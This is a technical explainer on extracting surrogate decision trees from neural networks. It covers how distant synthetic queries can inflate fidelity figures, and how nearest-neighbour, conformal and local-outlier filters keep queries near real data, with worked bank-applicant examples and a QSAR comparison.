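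| Tree | Rule | Near queries (100) | Distant queries (900) | All queries (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | Approve from age 33 | 95 | 500 | 595 |
| S2 | Approve from age 49 | 60 | 800 | 860 |

The algorithm picks S2, which agrees with the network on 86% of the queries, compared with 59.5% for S1. But on realistic applicants, S2 agrees with the network only 60% of the time, while S1 agrees 95% of the time.

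The trees differ only for people aged 33 to 48. Suppose 37 of the near queries fall in this band and the network approves 36 of them, while it refuses 330 of the 360 distant queries there. Choosing S2 therefore loses 35 matches with the network's decisions near the data and gains 300 far from it. As an explanation, S2 is badly wrong about applicants D, E and F, who are 36, 42 and 48. According to S2, the network refuses people their age, but it approves almost all of them.

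If the rates of agreement stay the same, S2 overtakes S1 once there are more than 105 distant queries for the 100 near ones, far fewer than the 900 in this example. The analyst could reverse the choice by discarding the distant queries or by counting each near query nine times.

The example depends on the network labelling near and distant inputs differently. There is some evidence that this happens in practice. Rahnama and Boström compared a network's scores for LIME's altered pictures with its scores for real images of the same predicted class, and found that the two distributions differed in all 188 of their image tests.

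### How much an overall figure can hide

Suppose that a report on the surrogate gives only the total disagreement D. Since d_far cannot be negative, the formula for D gives a limit on the disagreement near the data:

d_near ≤ D/(1 − α).

If D is 5% and nine tenths of the queries are distant, d_near can be as high as 0.05/0.1, or 50%. In a set of 1,000 queries, this would happen if all 50 disagreements fell among the 100 realistic ones.

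| Share of distant queries | Highest possible disagreement near the data, if the total is 5% |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 75% | 20% |
| 90% | 50% |
| 95% | 100% |

Even a very simple surrogate can reach this limit. Suppose the network approves all 900 distant applicants, as it might if its outputs revert to a constant, and 70 of the 100 realistic ones. A tree with no tests that approves everyone disagrees with the network on 30 queries, or 3% of the total. Those 30 are all realistic queries, so it disagrees on 30% of the realistic set, the most the formula allows. The analyst could report 97% fidelity for an explanation that gives no information about why the network refuses anyone.

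The formula gives the worst case, and actual losses can be much smaller. At the lowest tests of an evenly split TREPAN tree for heart disease, only about 3.4% of the patients are real. If every synthetic patient were distant, a tree that disagreed with the network on 3.4% of the patients at such a node could be disagreeing on all the real ones. Yet TREPAN's tree agreed with the network on about 94% of unseen real patients. Some of the synthetic patients were presumably realistic, and the network may have behaved similarly on many of the others.

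An analyst with enough held-out real data can measure d_near directly and does not need the formula. The formula is useful for judging someone else's fidelity figure when the test set contained synthetic samples. It assumes that the near queries are a fair sample of real inputs. If they cover only some kinds of applicant, a low d_near may not hold for the rest.

### When distant queries do no harm

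Step 2 is false if the surrogate can copy the network exactly. A perfect copy has D = 0, so the fitting algorithm doesn't have to give up agreement near the data, whatever the value of α. If the bank's network approves everyone aged 33 or over and refuses everyone younger, a tree with one test can match it on all 1,000 queries. The distant queries help here, because each one includes an age, which helps locate the cutoff.

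Most cases lie somewhere in between. Let S* be the surrogate that would agree best with the network near the data, and S the one that minimises D over all the queries. Because S has the lowest total, its disagreement near the data satisfies

d_near(S) − d_near(S*) ≤ α/(1 − α) · (d_far(S*) − d_far(S)).

Distant queries can therefore lower fidelity on real inputs only to the extent that S* does badly far from the data. If this best local description also holds elsewhere, as it does when the network follows one simple rule everywhere, it doesn't matter much where the queries are. The risk arises when the network changes its behaviour outside the data, and an analyst seldom knows in advance whether it does.

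Even a surrogate that could copy the network exactly needs enough queries to do so. Suppose a large tree can use one age cutoff for realistic applicants and another for the rest. With 1,000 near queries spread over ages 20 to 60, neighbouring ages are about 0.04 years apart, so the tree can locate the cutoff for realistic applicants very precisely. If 900 of those queries go to distant applicants instead, the spacing grows to about 0.4 years. That is still precise enough for a bank, but losing the same share of near queries could matter much more with many features. Adding distant queries without reducing the number of near ones would not have this effect.

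Larger trees are also harder to read. A tree may need thirty extra branches to match the network on impossible cases, such as people who started work before they were born. Its fidelity may then be perfect and its explanation still worse, since no applicant will ever reach those branches. Standard algorithms also choose tests one at a time from the top, using all the queries that reach each node, so many distant queries can determine the first test, which people are most likely to remember.

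### Explaining the model or the data

An auditor might object that the network's behaviour on strange inputs is real behaviour, and that an explanation should include it. A version of this dispute has long existed over Shapley values, which are calculated by leaving out some features and filling in values for them. Interventional Shapley values fill them in from other cases without regard to the remaining features, so they may combine an age of 24 with 36 years in work. Observational Shapley values draw only on values consistent with the remaining features.

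Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between interventional and observational methods depends on the purpose. Their first example is a bank that must tell rejected applicants what to change. They trained a logistic regression on loan records to predict default and ranked each applicant's features by both methods. Following each ranking, they then replaced up to ten features with their average values, one after another. The predicted odds of default fell much further with the interventional ranking. The observational method also gives credit to features that are merely correlated with the ones the model uses, and changing those doesn't change the prediction, so the applicant needs an explanation that is "true to the model".

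In the second example, a biologist wants to know which genes affect the response to a drug. Chen and colleagues took gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a linear model that uses as few genes as possible. This time the observational ranking recovered more of the 40, because the model had often used only one gene from a correlated group. The biologist cares about the genes and could replace the model with another, so the explanation should be "true to the data". Chen and colleagues recommend being true to the model for most uses of explanation.

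Their experiments give limited guidance on neural networks because both used linear models. A linear model applies the same formula to realistic and unrealistic inputs, so querying it far from the data can't reveal different behaviour. The results show how to share credit among correlated features, but not that a network's outputs far from the data are worth explaining.

In *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) object to evaluating a network where it has had no training, which they regard as garbage in, garbage out. But *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) points out that users and regulators may well want to know how a deployed model treats hypothetical cases, including ones off the data manifold. The question remains controversial, according to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026). Sarpong and Commey note that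 the two kinds of Shapley value agree only when the features are independent, and ask researchers to report which assumptions they used.

With surrogates, the choice is less stark than Chen's two terms suggest. A tree fitted only to realistic queries still takes every label from the network, including the wrong ones, so it is true to the model on the inputs it covers. The disagreement is over which inputs to cover. An auditor can have good reasons to include strange ones. A clerk may type 36 years in work instead of 6, an applicant may lie, or a new product may attract people unlike any in the records. Someone can also make a model answer unnatural queries differently from real ones, so tests on one kind of query are weak evidence about the other.

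A request to explain the network "everywhere" is incomplete because any set of queries gives some regions more weight than others. For example, sampling evenly over years in work produces a different set from sampling evenly over their logarithm. An auditor who worries about typing errors should generate typing errors and measure the surrogate's fidelity on them separately. For a few specific cases, querying the network directly is simpler than using a surrogate.

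If both kinds of input matter, two small trees can do better than one. In the example with one split, using S1 for the realistic applicants and S2 for the others would match the network on 95 + 800 = 895 of the 1,000 queries, more than either tree alone, and keep 95% fidelity for real customers. The auditor would then need a rule for choosing between the trees, which could be based on an applicant's distance to the nearest training point.

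## Rejecting queries by distance to the nearest training point

An analyst can also use this distance earlier, before fitting any tree, to decide which synthetic samples the network should label. The simplest form of nearest-neighbour rejection needs a generator, a way of measuring distance and a threshold τ:

1. Draw a candidate q from the generator.
2. Compute the distance from q to every training point and note the smallest, δ(q).
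3. Keep q if δ(q) ≤ τ. Otherwise discard it.
4. Repeat until there are enough candidates, then have the network label them.

A discarded candidate never reaches the network, so it costs some arithmetic but no query.

The rule keeps q exactly when q is within τ of at least one training point. The accepted region is therefore a union of balls of radius τ, one around each training point. The bank's data has two features, so the balls are discs. At τ = 0.05 they form eight separate regions. At 0.25 they merge into one, and by 0.75 they cover the whole square of permitted values, so the filter rejects nothing.

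All distances here are straight-line distances on the scaled columns, where a difference of 0.25 corresponds to ten years in age or ten years in work. A different scaling would change which queries are accepted, and a category such as occupation needs another kind of measure.

### ANN-DT

The idea of keeping queries near the training points goes back to the 1990s. *ANN-DT* (Schmitz, Aldrich and Gouws, 1999) queried networks with "samples interpolated from the training data set" and extracted binary decision trees from their outputs. It also worked for networks with numerical outputs, which earlier methods had not handled.

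Later descriptions of ANN-DT's queries are looser than "interpolated", which suggests points between the training examples. Dancey (2008), in *Tree Based Methods for Rule Extraction from Artificial Neural Networks*, writes that the new queries lie near existing examples, measured by either Euclidean (straight-line) distance or Gower's distance, which also handles categories. Arzamasov, Jochum and Böhm (2021), in *Pedagogical Rule Extraction to Learn Interpretable Models*, describe ANN-DT as drawing queries uniformly from balls centred on the training points. If this second description is right, ANN-DT doesn't reject anything, because every draw already lands inside a ball. Its queries would cover the same region as those the rejection rule keeps, but with different frequencies.

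In their version, Arzamasov and colleagues follow ANN-DT and set the radius to the average distance between a training point and its tenth nearest neighbour. With few features, this radius is large relative to the spacing between points. If points are scattered evenly, the tenth neighbour is on average about 3.5 times as far away as the first when there are two features, and about 1.3 times as far when there are ten.

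Dancey also explains how ANN-DT grows its tree. One version chooses the split that leaves the smallest weighted variance in the network's outputs:

V = Σ (|Sᵢ|/|S|) · Var(Sᵢ),

where S is the set of queries at a node and the Sᵢ are the subsets that the split creates. Suppose four queries have outputs of 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9. Their variance is 0.125, and a split down the middle reduces it to 0.0025. A second version first picks the feature that matters most to the network's output, by a form of significance analysis, and then uses the variance to place the split. In both, each leaf predicts the average output of its queries.

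Variance, like least squares, gives extreme outputs extra influence, so distant queries can do more harm to a tree for numerical outputs than to one that only counts classes.

Schmitz and colleagues report that ANN-DT compared favourably with CART in three case studies, but Arzamasov and colleagues credit it with an increase in accuracy on only one of the three datasets. Neither statement is good evidence for the distance limit itself, because ANN-DT also had extra queries and the network's labels, and a comparison with CART can't separate their effects from the limit's.

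### A threshold from the training data

If τ is too small, the filter accepts little more than copies of the training data, and if it is too large, the filter accepts almost anything. A natural reference for choosing τ is the usual distance from a training point to the nearest other training point. The analyst leaves the point itself out of the search because otherwise the distance would always be zero.

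| Applicant | Nearest other applicant | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | 0.141 |
| B | C | 0.112 |
| C | B | 0.112 |
| D | C and E (tie) | 0.212 |
| E | D and F (tie) | 0.212 |
| F | E | 0.212 |
| G | F | 0.250 |
| H | F | 0.461 |

In increasing order, the distances are 0.112, 0.112, 0.141, 0.212, 0.212, 0.212, 0.250 and 0.461. If we used the largest as the threshold, it would depend entirely on H, the isolated applicant. Using the seventh gives τ = 0.25, and seven of the eight applicants would meet this threshold if their own record were left out of the data.

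A synthetic 40-year-old with 16 years in work is at (0.50, 0.40) on the scaled axes. This point is 0.112 from both D and E, so the filter keeps it. The 24-year-old with 36 years in work is at (0.10, 0.90). The nearest applicant is E, 0.602 away, so the filter rejects the query.

The filter works less well on less extreme cases. Of the 64 possible pairs of recorded age and working life, eight belong to real applicants, 18 imply starting work before 16, and the other 38 imply starting at 16 or later. The table shows how many of each group the filter accepts at four thresholds.

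| τ | Real applicants accepted when left out (of 8) | Started at 16 or later (of 38) | Started before 16 (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 3 | 22 | 3 |
| 0.22 | 6 | 29 | 7 |
| 0.25 | 7 | 33 | 9 |
| 0.47 | 8 | 38 | 16 |

No value of τ separates the early starters from the people with possible careers. At τ = 0.25, the filter accepts half of the early starters, including a 22-year-old with 14 years in work, who would have started at eight but is only 0.224 from applicant B. It also rejects five people with possible careers, such as a 48-year-old with six years in work.

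With thousands of applicants instead of eight, real neighbours would be much closer together, so the same procedure would give a smaller τ and the discs would follow the edge of the data more tightly. The bank would probably also have records of people who started late, and the discs around those records would cover the 48-year-old.

The filter also relies on every row of the training data being correct. H has a disc too, so the filter accepts any query that differs from H by up to ten years in one feature and matches H in the other. If H's 12 years in work were a typing error for 32, the filter would be accepting queries around an applicant who never existed. Rules that require several neighbours guard against this.

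### What a leave-one-out threshold guarantees

The seventh of eight distances suggests that the filter will accept about seven real applicants in eight. The provable figure is slightly lower, and the argument for it is short:

1. Suppose a ninth applicant comes from the same population as the other eight, so that any order of the nine is equally likely. For each of the nine, take the distance to the nearest of the other eight people.
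2. The newcomer's distance is equally likely to have any rank from first to ninth. With a probability of at least 7/9, then, it is no larger than the seventh smallest of the other eight distances.
3. The newcomer can shorten those eight distances, by becoming someone's nearest neighbour, but can't lengthen them. The seventh smallest distance in the original table is therefore at least as large as the one in step 2.
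4. The filter therefore accepts the newcomer with a probability of at least 7/9, or 78%.

In general, setting τ to the k-th smallest of N leave-one-out distances accepts a new real point with a probability of at least k/(N + 1), provided the analyst chooses k before looking at the distances. This probability is an average over all the tables the bank might have collected, so it can be lower for a particular table.

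If many customers apply every year, an application's nearest neighbour will often be the same customer's application from the year before. The leave-one-out distances will then be tiny, and a threshold based on them will reject many new customers. Leaving out all of a customer's records together avoids this.

### Calibration on held-out points

Split-conformal calibration sets the threshold using real points held out from the filter's training data. It comes from conformal prediction, a family of methods that turn a score of how unusual an input looks into a statement with a known error rate. *Conformalised data synthesis* (Meister and Nguyen, 2025) applies conformal prediction to generating synthetic data. Its goal is to enlarge small training sets rather than explain networks, but the problem is similar because generated data is not guaranteed to be realistic.

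One score they describe adds up the distances from a point to its k nearest training points of the same class. With k = 1, and with classes ignored, this is simply δ(q). The method then works as follows:

1. Set aside n real points for calibration and use the rest as the filter's training points.
2. Compute the distance from each calibration point to its nearest training point.
3. For a candidate q, count the calibration points whose distance is at least δ(q). Add 1 to the count and divide by n + 1 to get a p-value.
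4. Keep q if its p-value is greater than ε, the share of real points the analyst is prepared to lose.

With 99 calibration points and ε = 0.05, the p-value is a multiple of 0.01 and must be at least 0.06 for q to be accepted. Five or more calibration points must therefore be at least as far from the training data as q. This is the same as setting τ to the 95th smallest of the 99 distances. In general, τ is the k-th smallest distance, where k is (n + 1)(1 − ε) rounded up.

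The guarantee again depends on ranks. If a new real point comes from the same population as the calibration points, its distance is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The filter accepts the point if that rank is 95 or lower, which happens with a probability of at least 95%. This probability, too, is an average over possible calibration sets. For one particular set of 99 points, the true acceptance rate typically differs from 95% by about two percentage points.

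Calibration at the 95% level needs at least 19 held-out points, because with fewer the formula gives a rank higher than how many there are. The bank's eight applicants are too few. Holding out four of them would support a guarantee of at most 80% and leave only four discs.

After calibration, the analyst can add the held-out points to the filter. Extra balls can only enlarge the accepted region, so the guarantee still holds. If the network did not train on these points, adding them suits a filter meant to accept realistic inputs, but not one meant to accept only inputs where training labels constrained the network.

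Meister and Nguyen drew on conformal clustering, which places a grid over the feature space and keeps the grid points with p-values above ε. If the score is nearest-neighbour distance, conformal clustering keeps the grid points inside the balls, so it selects the same region as the filter.

### A guarantee on one side only

Calibration controls how many real points the filter rejects but doesn't limit how many bad queries it accepts. Even a filter that accepts everything would meet the requirement to accept at least 95% of real points. Of the thresholds in the table, τ = 0.47 rejects the fewest real applicants but accepts the most early starters.

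The missing guarantee matters because a filter may have to remove most of the distant queries before the surrogate improves. In the earlier example with one split, 900 distant queries outweighed 100 realistic ones, and the fitting algorithm chose the worse tree. If a filter keeps 95 of the realistic queries and the trees' rates of agreement with the network stay the same, it must reject at least 801 of the 900 distant queries, or 89%, for the algorithm to choose the better tree. If a calibration report gives only the 95%, readers can't tell whether the filter rejected enough distant queries.

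To measure how many bad queries the filter rejects, the analyst needs queries that are known to be bad. In the bank example, a rule about the minimum working age identifies some of these. At τ = 0.25, the filter rejects only 50% of the early starters among the 64 pairs. An analyst who has such a rule should also apply it directly. The distance filter can then catch strange cases that no rule covers.

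The 5% of real points that the filter rejects can also all be of one kind. If one applicant in twenty has a history like H's, the filter could reject all of them and still meet its guarantee. A surrogate's fidelity for such people would then depend on very few queries. Meister and Nguyen note the same problem with classes, where errors can be concentrated in a small or difficult class while the overall rate stays correct. The usual remedy is to calibrate each class separately, which could also work for late starters if the bank has enough of them.

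All of this assumes that the population of applicants stays the same. If the bank starts lending to students, new applicants will no longer be interchangeable with the calibration points, and the filter may reject far more than 5% of them.

### How the accepted queries are distributed

Rejection removes queries outside the balls but keeps the generator's relative frequencies inside them. If g(q) is the generator's density and a is the share of its draws that pass, the accepted queries have density g(q)/a inside the balls, which need not match the real data's density there.

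Accepted queries can heavily over-represent isolated training points. Suppose a bigger bank has 1,000 applicants, of whom 990 form a dense group and ten are isolated. With τ = 0.05, suppose the discs around the group jointly cover 10% of the square, while those around the ten isolated applicants overlap with nothing. Each isolated disc covers about 0.79% of the square, for a total of 7.9%. If the generator is uniform, about 44% of the accepted queries will resemble the ten isolated applicants, who make up 1% of the data. Every accepted query is near a real person, but rare cases would make up almost half the data used to fit a small surrogate.

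Drawing directly from the balls, as Arzamasov and colleagues describe, gives a different result. The analyst picks a training point at random and then draws a point uniformly from the ball around it. Only 1% of these draws will fall near the ten isolated applicants. The density at q is

c(q)/(N·v),

where c(q) is the number of balls that contain q, N is the number of training points and v is the volume of one ball. With the original eight applicants and τ = 0.25, the point B is inside three discs (A's, B's and C's), while H is only inside its own. Queries are therefore three times as dense at B as at H.

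This overweights the overlaps if the analyst wants every part of the accepted region to count equally. Keeping each draw with probability 1/c(q) corrects this, because it cancels the c(q) in the formula and leaves a uniform density over the region. The isolated applicants would then again make up 44% of the queries.

For most explanations, correcting for overlaps seems a mistake. Balls overlap where the training points are crowded, so the uncorrected draws roughly follow the data, and Arzamasov and colleagues class the method as a variant of kernel density estimation. Fitting a surrogate to these draws puts the most weight on matching the network in common cases. An auditor who wants the same attention paid to unusual applicants has a reason to make the correction. As a middle course, an analyst who already has uniform queries that passed the filter can weight each one by c(q) when fitting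 the surrogate.

Ball draws can fall outside the permitted ranges of the features. At τ = 0.25, the disc around applicant A reaches ages as low as 12 and working lives as low as minus eight years, and 37% of the draws from it have a negative number of years in work. The analyst has to discard these separately.

The other fault appears when there are many features, because most of a ball's volume is then near its surface. One can draw uniformly from a ball in d dimensions by drawing d values from a standard normal distribution, rescaling them into a vector of length 1, and multiplying by τ·u^(1/d), where u is a random number between 0 and 1. The median distance from the centre is 0.71τ with two features and 0.93τ with ten, so with ten features half of the draws are nearly as far from their training point as the threshold allows.

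A single radius also sets the same limit in crowded and sparse regions. MUNGE, another generator that Arzamasov and colleagues describe, instead changes a training point's values by random amounts that depend on the distance to its nearest neighbour. Queries would stay close to B but spread far from H. It is doubtful that they should spread so far from H, since the network had no other training points nearby to learn from.

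### The cost of rejection

With two features, rejection takes little compute because about two thirds of uniform draws over the bank's square pass at τ = 0.25. With more features, that share can fall sharply.

A ball of radius τ in d dimensions has volume π^(d/2)·τ^d/Γ(d/2 + 1), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For d = 10 and τ = 0.2, the volume is (π⁵/120) × 0.2¹⁰, or about 0.00000026. The balls around 1,000 training points in a cube with sides of length 1 therefore fill at most about 0.00026 of the cube, so no more than about one in 3,830 queries drawn uniformly from it passes. The true share is lower if balls overlap or stick out of the cube.

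| Features | Largest possible share of uniform draws accepted (1,000 balls, τ = 0.2) |
|---|---|
| 6 | 1 in 3 |
| 8 | 1 in 96 |
| 10 | 1 in 3,830 |
| 20 | 1 in 3.7 trillion |

To collect 1,000 queries with ten features, the analyst would need at least 3.8 million draws on average. Comparing each draw with every training point would take 3.8 billion distance calculations, which an ordinary computer can manage, but the approach is infeasible with 20 features.

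These figures assume that τ stays at 0.2, but calibration would not always give that value. If real points were spread evenly through the ten-dimensional cube, a new real point would be as unlikely as any uniform draw to fall within 0.2 of a training point, so a threshold of 0.2 would reject almost all real data. Calibration would give a much larger τ, since the balls around the training points would need a radius of about 0.46 before their volumes even added up to the volume of the cube. A calibrated threshold as low as 0.2 therefore means that the real data occupy a tiny part of the cube. A uniform generator then places nearly all its draws where there are no data, and the low acceptance rate is a sign that the filter is needed.

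It is better to change the generator. Drawing from the balls avoids rejections for distance, because every draw is within τ of a training point. Correcting for overlaps does require discarding some draws. If a typical point in the accepted region is inside 20 balls, the correction keeps about one draw in 20, which is still far better than one in 3,830. The filter would also reject fewer draws from a generator that models how features vary together than from one that treats them separately.

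Tree-growing algorithms such as TREPAN add a further difficulty because their queries must satisfy all the tests on the path to a node. Suppose a node receives only applicants under 33 with more than 24 years in work. At τ = 0.25, only a tiny part of E's disc overlaps that region of the square, and only about one in 7,000 uniform draws that satisfy the tests will pass the filter. If the second test were "more than 25 years", no disc would overlap the node's region, and a program told to collect 1,000 queries there would never stop. The analyst should therefore cap the number of draws at each node. If hardly any queries have passed the filter when the program reaches the cap, the node can become a leaf, since few real applicants are likely to arrive there.

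## Judging a query by several neighbours

Suppose the generator invents a 58-year-old with 10 years in work. This query is 0.071 from applicant H, so the nearest-neighbour filter accepts it at τ = 0.25. The next closest applicants, E and F, are both 0.472 away, so if H's record is a typing error, no other applicant is close enough to justify accepting the query. *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy* (Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella, 2021) describes the same weakness in a score for how unfamiliar an input is to a network. The score relies on distances to single training points, so an input close to a noisy point wrongly looks familiar.

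A filter can guard against this by taking several neighbours into account.

### Four kinds of rule

Let r_k(q) be the distance from query q to its k-th nearest training point. With k = 1, this is the nearest-neighbour distance δ(q).

1. The k-th neighbour rule accepts q if r_k(q) ≤ τ, which means that at least k training points lie within τ of q.
2. The mean-distance rule accepts q if (r₁(q) + … + r_k(q))/k ≤ τ. One very close neighbour can make up for others that are farther away.
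3. A local-radius rule gives each training point xᵢ its own radius tᵢ. It accepts q if q is within tᵢ of at least one xᵢ.
4. The local outlier factor measures how sparse the data are around q compared with the data around q's neighbours. The rule accepts q if the factor is below a limit.

The name "kNN score" can refer to either of the first two rules. *Catalyst* uses it for the mean distance, while *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) uses the k-th distance. Sun and colleagues found that the two rules performed about equally well when each used its best k.

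There are also two quite different ways to set local radii. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, let each ball reach its centre's k-th nearest neighbour, so isolated points get the largest balls. Sahigara, Ballabio and colleagues (2013), in *Defining a novel k-nearest neighbours approach to assess the applicability domain*, give isolated points the smallest:

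1. Compute each training point's mean distance to its k nearest neighbours.
2. Find the quartiles Q1 and Q3 of these means, and set a cutoff at Q3 + 1.5(Q3 − Q1), the usual box-plot rule for outliers.
3. Set tᵢ to the average distance from xᵢ to all the other training points within the cutoff. If there are none, use the smallest radius found for any other training point.

The local outlier factor, which Breunig and colleagues introduced in 2000, uses a reach distance, reach(q, x) = max(D(q, x), r_k(x)). Taking the maximum keeps one tiny distance from dominating the result. The local density of q is 1 divided by its average reach to its k nearest neighbours. The factor is the average local density of those neighbours divided by the local density of q. A value near 1 means q's surroundings are about as crowded as its neighbours', and a value of 3 means they are about a third as crowded.

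### The 58-year-old under each rule

Each rule in the table with a single limit sets it at the seventh smallest of the eight applicants' own values, as with τ = 0.25. The local-radius rules compare the query's distance from H with H's radius.

| Rule | Value for the 58-year-old | Limit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 0.071 | 0.250 | Accept |
| Second neighbour | 0.472 | 0.461 | Reject |
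| Third neighbour | 0.472 | 0.570 | Accept |
| Mean distance, k = 2 | 0.271 | 0.355 | Accept |
| Radius reaching the second neighbour | 0.071 | 0.492 | Accept |
| Radius from the box-plot cutoff, k = 2 | 0.071 | 0.191 | Accept |
| Local outlier factor, k = 2 | 1.50 | 1.30 | Reject |

The second-neighbour rule rejects the query by only 0.011. The third-neighbour rule accepts it because E and F are equally far away, so the query's value stays at 0.472 while the limit rises. The local outlier factor counts both E and F because they tie for second place. With so few rows, the choice of quartile formula also affects the result. The usual spreadsheet formula puts the box-plot cutoff at 0.375, so H has no neighbours within it and gets the smallest radius. Another common formula puts the cutoff at 0.465, which brings in F and raises H's radius to 0.461.

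The second-neighbour rule at τ = 0.461 accepts more queries overall than the nearest-neighbour rule at τ = 0.25, because its larger threshold lets in queries on both sides of the curve through A to G. Of the 18 pairs of recorded age and working life that imply starting work before 16, it accepts 14, compared with nine under the nearest-neighbour rule. Of the 38 other invented pairs, it accepts 34, compared with 33. The four it rejects all imply starting work after 50, and H is the only applicant close to them.

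### The link to density

The k-th neighbour distance also gives an estimate of the density p(x). The derivation is short:

1. A ball of radius r in d dimensions has volume V·r^d, where V is the volume of a ball of radius 1.
2. If p hardly varies inside the ball, a real input falls in it with a probability of about p(x)·V·r^d.
3. Now let r be r_k(x), the radius at which the ball reaches the k-th of the N training points. The ball then contains a share k/N of the data.
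4. Setting the probability equal to the share gives p(x) ≈ k/(N·V·r^d).

For a fixed k, the estimated density falls as r_k grows. Rejecting queries with r_k above τ is therefore the same as rejecting those with an estimated density below k/(N·V·τ^d), and it doesn't require fitting a model of the data.

With eight applicants, the estimate is very rough. At the 58-year-old's position it is 8.0 for k = 1, 0.36 for k = 2 and 0.54 for k = 3, where an even spread over the square would give 1. At any training point, the estimate for k = 1 is infinite.

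Larger datasets reduce this noise, but step 2 still fails at a sharp edge, such as the one created by the minimum working age. Just inside the edge, about half the ball is empty, so the estimate is about half the true density. Just outside, the true density is zero, but the estimate is positive because r_k is finite everywhere.

The formula also needs the right dimension d. Points on a ring have two coordinates but lie along a curve, so d should be 1. If the analyst uses d = 2, the estimated density keeps growing as more data arrive. The k-th neighbour rule still ranks queries sensibly, because the ranking doesn't depend on d, but the estimates are no longer probabilities per unit of area. If one part of the data lies along a curve and another fills a plane, distances in the two parts can't be compared directly.

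### Choosing k

A small k gives noisy estimates, with a relative error of about 1/√k, or 100% for one neighbour and 20% for 25. A large k needs a large ball, which blurs together regions of different density. In their theoretical analysis, Sun and colleagues quote a limit on the average error that combines the two effects. With d as the local dimension of the data, it is of order

(k/N)^(1/d) + √(1/k).

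Setting the two terms equal gives k = N^(2/(d+2)). For 1,000 training points, k is about 32 in two dimensions, 10 in four and 3 in ten. The formula ignores constants, so these values are only a starting point.

Sahigara and colleagues chose k by experiment. They split their training data at random 1,000 times, held out a fifth each time and recorded how many held-out chemicals the filter accepted. Very small values of k gave erratic results, but beyond those the choice made little difference. They therefore suggest using the cube root of N in many applications, which is 10 for 1,000 points, the same as the formula gives with four dimensions. Like calibration, their procedure uses only real data and so favours a loose filter, which is why they avoided large values of k.

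The number of neighbours should also grow with the dataset. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, Sun and colleagues got the best results with k = 1,000. When they kept a random 1% of the images, the best k was 10. This is because r_k in the density formula depends on k and N only through the ratio k/N, so both settings measure roughly the same distance.

### Which verdict is right

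H is a real applicant in the table, so a 58-year-old with 10 years in work is quite plausible. If the bank keeps lending to people who start late, a surrogate should describe how the network treats them. But the table contains only one such person, and no distance rule can distinguish a rare career from a typing error. The bank can look up H's file, which would settle the question better than any choice of k.

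If the filter rejects the 58-year-old, the surrogate still receives the network's label for H, because recorded applicants can be used as queries without passing the filter. But the surrogate loses the extra queries around H, which would help show how the network treats similar people if H's record is correct.

The same thing can happen to a whole group. Suppose ten late starters lie close together and far from everyone else. A query among them has ten close neighbours, so it can pass the k-th neighbour rule up to k = 10 but probably not at k = 11. If a real member of the group is left out of the data, it has only nine close neighbours. The analyst should therefore keep k below the size of the smallest group the explanation has to cover. This conflicts with the noise calculation, which suggested about 32 neighbours for 1,000 applicants with two features. Calibrating τ to accept 95% of real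 applicants won't protect the group either, because the group makes up only 1% of the data.

One way to protect rare cases is to start from the real points and find synthetic samples for each. Alahyari, Mehdipour Ghobadlou and Domaratzki (2025) do this in *Regression Augmentation With Data-Driven Segmentation* to add samples to the sparse parts of training sets. They train a generator on the rare points alone and draw 10,000 candidates. For each rare point, they find the three closest candidates, using a distance that accounts for correlations between features, and keep the closest one not already taken. Every rare point normally gets a synthetic sample, even if few other points resemble it. But the method sets no upper limit on the distance, so an analyst who used it for queries would need to add one. It would also keep synthetic samples for rare points that are just typing errors.

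### When density varies

A single threshold works well when the data are about equally dense everywhere. Suppose a bank has a main group of 900 applicants, typically 0.01 from their nearest neighbours, and a second group of 100, typically 0.10 from theirs. To accept 95% of real applicants, the filter has to accept about half of the second group, so τ must be about 0.10. Around the main group, the filter then accepts queries up to 0.10 from the nearest applicant, which is ten times the typical spacing there. Lowering τ to 0.02 would fix this but reject nearly all of the second group.

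Using a larger k doesn't solve the problem, because a filter still compares r_k with the same threshold everywhere. The value of r_k does adapt to the data, shrinking in dense regions and growing in sparse ones "without manual tuning", which *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (2026), a paper on choosing test inputs for neural networks, lists as an advantage of neighbour-based density estimation.

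Balls that reach each point's k-th neighbour adapt to how closely the points are spaced, with radii of around 0.01 in the main group and 0.10 in the second. They work poorly for an isolated point such as H, whose ball would be the largest in the bank's table.

The box-plot method avoids that problem but handles the second group badly. Nine tenths of the applicants have mean distances close to 0.01, so both quartiles and the cutoff are also close to 0.01. No member of the second group has a neighbour within the cutoff, so all 100 get the smallest radius, as if each were an outlier. Sahigara and colleagues present their method as useful for data with wide regions of low density, but it fails in this example because a group that makes up a tenth of the data has little effect on the quartiles.

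The local outlier factor would be close to 1 in the middle of either group. A query 0.10 outside the main group would have a factor of around 10, so a limit of, say, 2 would reject it without rejecting queries in the middle of the second group. But like the k-th neighbour rule, the factor has trouble with small groups. Once k exceeds the group's size, some of the neighbours belong to a denser group, and the comparison makes the small group look abnormal.

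### Chemical prediction models

Chemists use neighbour rules to decide when to trust a quantitative structure–activity relationship (QSAR) model, which predicts a compound's properties from its structure. The model's applicability domain is the set of compounds for which its predictions count as reliable. Under OECD principles from 2004, a model should have a defined applicability domain before regulators rely on it.

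Sahigara and colleagues tested several ways of defining this domain for a neural network that predicts how strongly chemicals build up in living organisms. The network took five input features and was trained on 378 chemicals and tested on 95. Q² is a version of R² for test data.

| Method | Test chemicals kept (of 95) | Q² on those kept |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 95 | 0.797 |
| Mean distance to 5 neighbours, one threshold | 87 | 0.797 |
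| Separate radii, k = 15 | 91 | 0.803 |
| Density from the 15th neighbour | 91 | 0.806 |
| Convex hull | 73 | 0.789 |
| Density from optimised bell curves | 66 | 0.831 |

The neighbour rules made almost no difference to accuracy. Six test chemicals had errors of more than two standard units, and each of the three rules excluded only one of them, the same one each time. Most of the chemicals they excluded had smaller errors. The bell curves gave the best score, but only after discarding nearly a third of the test set.

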